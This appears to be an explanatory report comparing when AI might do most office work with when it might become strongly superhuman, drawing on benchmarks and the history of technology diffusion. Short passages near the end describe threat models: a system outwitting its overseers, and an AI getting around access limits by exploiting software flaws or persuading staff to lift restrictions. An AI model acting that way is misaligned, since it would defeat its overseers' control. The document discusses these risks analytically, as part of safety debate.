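# Will AI take over most work before it becomes strongly superhuman?

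## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude began as programs that answered questions in text. Their developers have since turned them into agents, programs that take a goal, operate a computer and work through many steps without a person approving each one. It now looks possible that companies and governments will hand agents most desk work, and that developers will build systems far more capable than the best human experts. These are separate events, though people who talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) often give a single date for both. They could happen in either order, and the question is which will happen first.

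### Two thresholds

Deep integration means that AI does more than half of all cognitive and operational work, measured by wage value, and that people could not quickly take that work back. Operational work means running an organisation's daily processes, such as scheduling, ordering stock, settling claims and monitoring equipment. The measure excludes manual work.

Wage value weights each task by what an employer would pay a person to do it. Suppose an insurer spends £100 million a year on office staff, including £5 million for writing letters and £50 million for settling claims. If AI writes nine-tenths of the letters, it does 4.5% of the work. If it also settles all the claims, its share rises to 54.5%. The wages have to be those from before the AI was introduced, because a task becomes cheap once a machine does it. Output that nobody would have paid a person to produce, such as a fortieth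 draft of a slogan, doesn't count.

The condition about taking work back matters as much as the 50% line. An insurer that kept its claims handlers can switch the software off at short notice and get by, if not smoothly, but one that let them go five years ago has also lost its training scheme and probably its written procedures.

Strongly superhuman AI is AI far better than the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. Most forecasters use a lower standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, lists common alternatives, including two lower standards. "High-level machine intelligence" can mean AI that carries out most professions at least as well as a typical person. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, matches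 or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers also use one term for different levels of ability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" both for AI that fully automates AI research and for AI that does all digital tasks.

"Far better" has no unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI test scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the scale, while one more point on an AI test may represent a trivial gain or an enormous one. A rougher check is whether human experts can still improve the AI's work. In chess, the top programs are now so strong that a grandmaster's advice adds almost nothing to their play. If advice from the best chemists, lawyers and strategists added as little to AI's work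 in their fields, few people would dispute that AI was far better than humans.

### Capability, adoption and diffusion

"Strongly superhuman" describes AI's capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests it or sets it up properly, while "deep integration" describes the economy. Getting from one to the other takes adoption, the decision to use AI at all, and diffusion, the slower spread of a technology together with the reorganisation that makes it useful. For example, a system that settles insurance claims correctly in a trial has shown capability, and an insurer that buys licences for it has adopted it. Diffusion happens when insurers across the country redesign their claims departments and agree with regulators on who is responsible for mistakes. Capability determines the automatable share, which is the part of work, by value, that AI could do with modest setup. Diffusion determines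 how much of that work AI actually does, which is the automated share.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it enters widely used products and when its effects show up in productivity or employment. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the two are predicting different things.

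Survey answers are very sensitive to exactly what is asked. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, which they interpret full automation as requiring. Wording must also explain some of the gap, since they note that different framings of the same definition shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

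### Breadth, depth and authority

Integration has three dimensions. Breadth is how many people and organisations use AI, depth is how much of their work it does, and authority is what it may decide without human review. A ministry where every official polishes emails with a chatbot has high breadth but almost no depth or authority. A bank whose software blocks suspicious payments on its own has given AI real authority over one narrow task.

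Authority is what people let a system do. It is easy to confuse with autonomy, which is what a system can do unaided and which Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework includes as a separate scale. People may give a mediocre system a great deal of authority and a brilliant one none.

AI use can be much further along on one dimension than on another, as it is in OpenAI's research department, one of the heaviest users of AI. Agent use there is broad. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On depth, the results are mixed. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On authority, OpenAI says humans are still a core part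 of the research loop.

The definition of deep integration sets a number only for depth, but authority matters indirectly because it affects whether people can take the work back. They can if they review every output, since that keeps up their skill to do the work themselves, but they probably can't if nobody has looked at the decisions for years.

### Four possible outcomes

In the integration-first outcome, AI takes over most desk work while it is still roughly human-level. It is about as good as a competent professional at most cognitive work, with some strengths and gaps, and the best human experts still match or outperform it in many fields.

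In the capability-first outcome, a developer builds strongly superhuman AI while most organisations still use weaker systems for minor tasks. More people have come to expect this outcome lately. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that development at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the figure is.

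The two thresholds might also fall within about a year of each other. Both would be hard to date, so a gap that short would amount to a tie. This could happen if, for example, a system were capable enough to speed up its own deployment, a possibility Sarma and colleagues raise as a reason not to rely too heavily on historical delays.

Integration may also stay partial for a long time, with AI doing a fifth or a third of cognitive work for decades. This outcome can overlap with capability coming first, since strongly superhuman AI could arrive while most of the economy still avoided relying on it.

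Which outcome seems to be ahead depends heavily on how "superhuman" and "integrated" are defined. If "superhuman" meant beating nearly all specialists at set problems in mathematics, AI would already have qualified by late 2026. It would also have counted as integrated in some countries if that meant only that most people use it, since the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put use above half the population there. Under the stricter definitions above, AI had reached neither threshold, and either could still come first.

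The order matters for risk because it changes where danger would come from and how much warning people would have. If AI takes over most work first, it may gain integration leverage, the power that comes from running work people depend on, even if it is no smarter than they are. Societies would at least have had years of experience with its failures. If AI becomes strongly superhuman first, the concern is that a system in a handful of data centres could outwit the people overseeing it when hardly any institution has experience with AI in a position of trust. In either case there may be a point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a loss of control, but the precautions worth taking before that point differ.

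### The puzzle in late 2026

By November 2026, the strongest systems scored close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests written for them, while most firms still used AI lightly. What the tests measure partly explains this gap.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions whose answers a computer can check. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. Mowshowitz makes a larger claim in *AI #196*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter. He writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major result. If the proof holds up, it will tell us a good deal about AI's ability in mathematics but little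 about whether AI can do a job like claims handling.

ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar abstract puzzle worlds and scores how efficiently it learns to get through them. GPT-6 Astra's headline score is 99.9%, achieved with a "harness" (software that manages a model's memory and actions) that used some of OpenAI's own features. With a neutral harness, it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-endedness of the real world.

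The measure closest to ordinary work is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, lets the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve. In simplified form,

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

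where P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the horizon and b the steepness of the decline. At t = h the chance is one half. If b is 1, the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time is only a quarter of h, which is why headlines about the 50% figure flatter the systems as far as dependable work goes. Nor does the horizon measure how long an agent can run by itself. It is a scale of difficulty.

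In early 2025 the best model's horizon was around 110 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from November 2026, added much longer tasks. According to press accounts of the update relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and its peers now manage tasks of about one working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

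The one-week figure is less reliable than the 110-minute figure, though. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, and that the people METR times start without prior context, like a new hire. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

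Models appear to do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast the gap is closing.

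In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam looks instead at real assignments inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, he finds time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Some gap is unsurprising, because a person who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, and staff may save their harder jobs for better agents. Accounting for these effects could shrink the gap, but the gaps Naam finds are well over tenfold, and they come from the kind of work that fears of runaway AI progress are based on.

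### Why "human-level" is a blurry phrase

An AI system that can do research mathematics may still be unable to count the objects in a photograph, which a human mathematician could do. Bengio and colleagues call such ability "jagged": leading systems answer expert-level science questions but make mistakes about physical space or fail to recover from a simple error in a long task. The newest models are still uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

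Training probably explains much of the pattern. Developers improve models by rewarding right answers, which works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to fields where answers are harder to check.

An average over such a profile can come out at "human-level" without resembling any human. Sarma and colleagues cite a test battery, modelled on the theory behind human intelligence tests, that gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, 57% of a well-educated adult's range, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. The 57% is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to replace an employee. A claims handler who forgets every customer overnight is a poor hire even with a doctorate in mathematics, so a system's weakest necessary skill often limits how much work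 it can take over. Its strongest skills make headlines, and in fields such as cyberattack they may be enough to make it dangerous. A jagged system can therefore seem superhuman at mathematics while still falling short in an office job.

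## How long have earlier technologies taken to spread, and why?

Most earlier technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopted them. A graph of the share of users over time is therefore S-shaped.

### The S-curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest, and Edwin Mansfield later did much the same for twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the study of diffusion back to this work. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

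F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where F is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, t0 is the moment when half of them have, and k sets the speed. The curve rises at the rate kF(1 − F). Growth is slow at the start because there are few users for others to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to convert.

A convenient way to express the speed is the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% use. Rearranging the formula gives

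k(t − t0) = ln(F / (1 − F))

At 10% use, F/(1 − F) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. The curve therefore passes 10% at (ln 9)/k years before the midpoint and 90% at (ln 9)/k years after it. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2(ln 9)/k years, or about 4.4/k. That is about 15 years if k is 0.3 a year, and about 4.4 years if k is 1 a year.

Economists disagree about why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In some models, it spreads like an epidemic, because people hold back until they learn from users that the technology works. In others, potential users know enough but differ in what they would gain, so large firms with skilled staff adopt first and the rest wait until it pays. Both kinds of model can fit the same data, but they have different implications for AI. Free chatbots let people see for themselves what AI can do, which should speed adoption if lack of knowledge is the obstacle, but more publicity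 won't help if firms are holding back because they would lose money by switching.

The formula also assumes that everybody eventually adopts. To drop that assumption, modellers replace the 1 on top with a lower ceiling. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which models rapid automation, assumes as its midpoint that AI could technically do 60% of the economy's tasks and that firms would eventually automate 80% of those. That sets the ceiling at 48%, and a larger k would only get the economy there sooner. Chen's tasks include manual work and the percentages are assumptions, so the 48% isn't a forecast that AI will fall just short of deep integration. Early adoption data can't do much to test the percentages, because a curve heading for 30% looks almost the same near the start as one heading for 90%.

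A more serious problem with using the curve to estimate when deep integration will happen is that it counts users, while deep integration depends on how intensively they use the technology. The curve describes the number of users reasonably well, but *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies no longer follow a logistic path once the data include how intensively each adopter uses them.

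### Why factories took forty years to electrify

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses the history of electricity to explain why productivity growth was disappointing at the time, even though computers were improving quickly. Electric motors first drove factory machinery around 1883, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs what happened in factories between those dates.

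Before electricity, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if a different layout would have suited the work better. The shafts and belts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room.

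The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the rest of their equipment. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Electricity let mills use water power from miles away, but for large plants with good steam engines, it often cost more than steam.

During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then shut down one department while another worked late, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

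The big improvement came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. This often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the machines in groups, and most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. But without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building, let in daylight and add a new wing without stopping production. The engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports in 1901, estimated that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These estimates came from early enthusiasts, but the estimated gains were far larger than any possible saving on coal.

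Even so, unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes most of the delay to old factories that still worked, because scrapping them rarely paid. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. Many factory owners didn't know how to use motors well, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

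Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Putting the 1909 and 1929 figures into the logistic formula gives a k of about 0.12, or roughly 37 years from 10% to 90%. Even that overstates how fast factories really changed, because the figures include motors that only turned the old shafts.

According to David and Wright, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it for about three decades before 1919. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. The acceleration showed up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was probably a large part of it, but they warn against attributing the whole acceleration to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, industrial wages had risen 50% to 70%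 relative to prices in a decade, and employers had become choosier about whom they hired.

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in each. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite its history to argue that AI will take decades to change the economy.

### Fast arrival, shallow use

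*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This lag ends when a technology first arrives in a country, so the rise from 10% to 90% use takes additional time.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, used data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used afterwards. They found that poorer countries had been catching up with richer ones on arrival dates, but the gap in intensity of use persisted. A country might get its first tractors only a few years after its neighbours and still have far fewer per farm half a century later.

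Fink and colleagues have since extended the data to 31 technologies, with an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some recent technologies still spread slowly, with electric cars taking 37 years from a 1973 prototype and solar power taking 56 from the first silicon cell. AI services reach users through the internet, so their lag should be closer to 4G's. Most countries had access to a chatbot within months of its release, so this part of the delay has nearly vanished for AI.

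The gap in how intensively developing and advanced economies use technologies has not closed. Developing economies use the average technology in the sample about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Fink and colleagues report that mobile networks are an exception, with 4G at 135%, but their 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people without a phone. This is therefore weak evidence that digital technologies close the gap in use.

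These averages may also understate how slow diffusion can be, because the studies concentrate on major technologies that both rich and poor countries eventually adopted and leave out the ones that stalled. They therefore provide little evidence about how likely AI is to stay partially integrated for decades.

### The productivity J-curve

Electrification shows that reorganisation takes time. Reorganisation also costs money, and statistics don't count much of that spending as investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this produces a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips or stagnates after a new technology arrives and then rises steeply.

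Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who settle 100,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system and takes ten of them off their usual work to rewrite procedures, clean up old records and test the software. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesigned claims process as output, even though it is valuable. Two years later the same 100 people settle 150,000 claims. Measured productivity now overstates the technology's benefit, because part of the increase is a return on the earlier, uncounted work.

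If this is right, weak productivity growth in the first years of AI use is very little evidence of whether AI is useful, because we would see it both if AI were useless and if firms were still preparing to use it well. People could use the same argument to excuse any disappointing technology, so applying the J-curve to AI requires separate evidence that firms are spending on reorganisation as well as buying licences.

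US manufacturing roughly followed a J-curve. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. This is suggestive at best, because the J-curve concerns investment that the statistics miss, and these figures cover only recorded capital.

### AI compared with the PC and the internet

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which cites work by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming comparing the three technologies. The PC was slower still. The first mass-market models went on sale in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American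 homes to have one.

AI has spread faster partly because it builds on those two technologies. People could try a chatbot in 2023 by typing a question into a device they already owned, whereas a PC user in 1981 first had to buy an expensive machine and learn to operate it. Appel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI, also give existing digital infrastructure and ease of use as reasons.

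The comparison covers only how widely the technologies are used, and there are signs that intensity of use is again uneven. In August 2025, use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was more than 20 times higher in Singapore than in Nigeria. Complex uses may also require changes much closer to rearranging a factory than to opening an account. Appel and colleagues suggest that these uses require a company to gather information scattered across its files and its employees' heads, and that for some firms this will mean costly work on data and organisation.

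### A technology that can help install itself

Factory owners who installed electric motors needed help deciding where to put the lathes. Detroit Edison had to send engineers, and their number was limited. An AI agent can itself read an insurer's old software, write the code that connects it to a new system, draft the procedures and answer the staff's questions. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could speed up its own diffusion by working out how to use it, as skilled workers did with earlier technologies.

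Under the logistic formula, going from 10% to 90% takes about 15 years if k stays at 0.3 a year. If k starts at 0.3 but doubles every two years because AI does more and more of the installation, the same rise takes about five. Nobody has measured such an effect, and the two-year doubling is only an illustration. But it shows why the 37 years for factory motors is a poor forecast for AI, even if every cause of the old delay still exists in some form.

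Some of those causes look weaker for AI. An office has no steam engine to write off, although it may have software from the 1980s that is risky to change. New firms can also skip the conversion. Devine notes that utilities found it easier to sell electric drive to companies putting up new buildings than to those that already generated their own power. If AI makes it cheap to start an insurer with almost no claims staff, the old insurers may lose their customers before they finish reorganising, and deep integration could come through competition.

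Rapid improvement can also slow adoption. A firm that expects a much better system next year has a reason to put off an expensive redesign, especially if the new system will need less preparation. This would limit how extensively firms use AI more than how many firms use it, since trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, while rebuilding a department around one is hard to undo.

We can learn least from earlier technologies about how long people will take to trust AI with authority. Factory owners who installed electric motors did not have to decide whether to let them approve payments or dismiss employees. An AI agent could write an insurer's new claims procedure in an afternoon, but the insurer's managers might still want to see how the agent handles a full year of storms, frauds and lawsuits before they let it pay claims without review.

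## Does slow diffusion limit what AI can do to the world?

If organisations take decades to rebuild their work around AI, even a sudden advance in capability might change the world only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society while people and institutions kept control of them. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its future and to recommend how to treat it. They call the prediction their median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

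### Four stages, four speed limits

The argument starts from a chain of four stages, in which researchers develop a method, companies build applications with it, early adopters learn to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. The method is the large language model, the application is a code editor with AI built in, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Adaptation would be "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to suit one person.

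Different factors limit the speed of each stage. New methods depend on computing power and new ideas, applications need testing, and early adopters need time to learn which answers they can trust. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

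Speeding up one stage does little if the others stay slow. Suppose it takes one year to develop a better model, two to build a product that works with an insurer's records, three for staff to learn the product and ten for legal and organisational change. If AI research became instantaneous, the total would fall only from sixteen years to fifteen. AI that helped with its own deployment would shorten some of the later stages too, but it would do less to resolve a dispute over who pays when the system wrongly refuses a claim.

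The chain also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust headline adoption figures. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They suggest that, measured by intensity of use, AI might even be spreading more slowly than the PC did. They also cite "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered these models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share among paying users was under 7%, according to Narayanan, as quoted by O'Reilly.

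This example became less persuasive in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived with a switch that chose the thinking model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of such models rose dramatically. The barrier was real, but much of it disappeared when OpenAI redesigned the product, and hundreds of millions of people didn't have to learn anything. Some barriers that look like slow human habits may be the result of poor design.

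### Cautious institutions and bold users

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest uptake where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as scoring defendants for risk of reoffending or families for risk of child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

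Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good illustration of why institutions hesitate to adopt AI. The hospital software company's tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its predictions in the test data partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Such errors are easy to miss in a complex model, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks.

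*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the main reply, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, so these are the wrong adopters to watch. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Hospitals may lack a good sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking the hospital, and the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of respondents in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

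The two figures are so far apart that they probably count different things, and neither measures how often an answer changed a patient's treatment. But they are easier to reconcile if we separate how widely doctors use AI from how much it is allowed to decide. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription. This kind of use can spread through a profession in a year or two because nobody has to approve it, while a hospital that lets software prescribe needs new rules, new insurance and a good deal of evidence. The AI Futures Project is probably right about how fast informal use spreads, but deep integration requires the kind of adoption that needs approval, which is slower.

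The project also considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies are lightly regulated, are skilled at using AI and can start using a model as soon as it works, so diffusion through the wider economy hardly constrains them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it is a large omission from an argument about what AI can do to the world, because military rivalry is one of the likelier reasons for giving AI authority early.

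### Why a high score isn't enough

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability–reliability gap" for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. They think it has been a major obstacle to useful agents, even for fairly low-stakes work such as booking travel.

The gap matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes twenty steps 82% of the time, but at 95% it does so only 36% of the time. To complete all twenty 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes do better than this formula implies. Even so, an insurer that settles thousands of claims a day may care more about the last percentage point of reliability than about more advanced abilities,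 such as proving theorems.

Test scores can also mislead because of what the tests leave out. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers, but the exam mostly tests whether people can recall and apply facts, which language models do well. Researchers can easily test how well a model sorts legal requests by area of law, because there are clear right answers, but court filings are harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks whose automation would change a profession most are usually the hardest to test. Psychologists would say the tests have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure.

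The gap Naam found between test scores and real assignments inside AI companies fits this argument well, but a constant gap would only delay AI's effects. At Google the gap was about fortyfold, or a little over five doublings. If horizons on real assignments doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest they do on its test tasks, they would reach the current test level in about 19 months. The gap could hold AI back for decades only if it kept widening or the trend slowed sharply.

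### Does progress itself depend on deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that capability takes time to spread and also that it grows through use. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repetition, because better software lets them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that process has taken more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost chess game and developers had to expand testing cautiously with each round.

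They expect many kinds of work to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest. An AI may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and for complex work in each firm. Gaining new knowledge can also require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, which societies won't let AI companies scale up at will. If all this is right, capability can't get very far ahead of integration, because AI improves partly through wider use.

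The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Self-driving cars have needed much longer because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and the project sees no reason why future AI should stay that way. The comparison slightly understates how much learning the teenager needs, since he or she comes to the first lesson with 16 or so years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. But it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

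Another question in the project is how efficient an AI would need to be to learn something about society from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. Learning this way would still require some deployment, since the conversations are a form of it, but this form is shallow and very fast, and a developer can use it without waiting for firms to reorganise. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, even that may be unnecessary. AI therefore probably needs a lot of feedback from the world in medicine and management but little in programming, the field that matters most for building better AI.

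### Self-improvement, intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion would limit even AI that can improve itself, and say their argument holds however fast methods advance. In their view, benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. The limits on deployment lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Even if a brilliant AI invents a cancer drug, it takes five years to find out whether patients survive that long. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve self-improving AI.

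The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently capable system could also loosen the external limits, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The disagreement is therefore about whether being far better at thinking enables AI to get things done where other people make the rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They consider AI another such tool and see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than people using it. They reject "superintelligence" as usually conceived and prefer to discuss how greater capability leads to greater power, which could lead to a loss of control.

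People can intervene at two points in the sequence. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a highly capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power. They want audits before and during use, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and "least privilege", the cybersecurity rule of giving a program access only to what its task requires. Under that rule, an AI that settles claims could not change its own payment limits, however capable it was.

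Distinguishing an AI system's ability from its access is useful because the two are separate. But limiting access works as a defence only if the system can't use its ability to get more. It might find a flaw in the software that restricts it or persuade an employee to lift a restriction. It is therefore especially important whether "AI as Normal Technology" is right to predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The paper makes the same prediction for forecasting geopolitical events, where it argues that chance sets a limit that good human teams have nearly reached.

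Slow diffusion also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow diffusion to delay AI's effects on jobs, don't rely on it to limit misuse, because an attacker can do harm without any organisation having to adopt anything. They separated these two arguments, which readers had often confused, when they restated their position in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. Against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and recommend measures such as stronger defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

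### What the thesis implies for the order

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and, in the long run, perhaps to automate most cognitive tasks. They don't expect strongly superhuman AI to follow, so their view is not a prediction that integration will come first. They deny that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI, and they decline to forecast what comes after the world they describe.

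They also expect people to keep control as integration proceeds, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing AI systems and checking their work. The wage measure of deep integration uses wages from before AI, so AI could pass the 50% line in such a world while nearly everyone still had a job. People might still be unable to take the work back, just as a modern textile company controls its looms but couldn't return to weaving by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor's future might therefore qualify as deep integration even if everything went as they hope.

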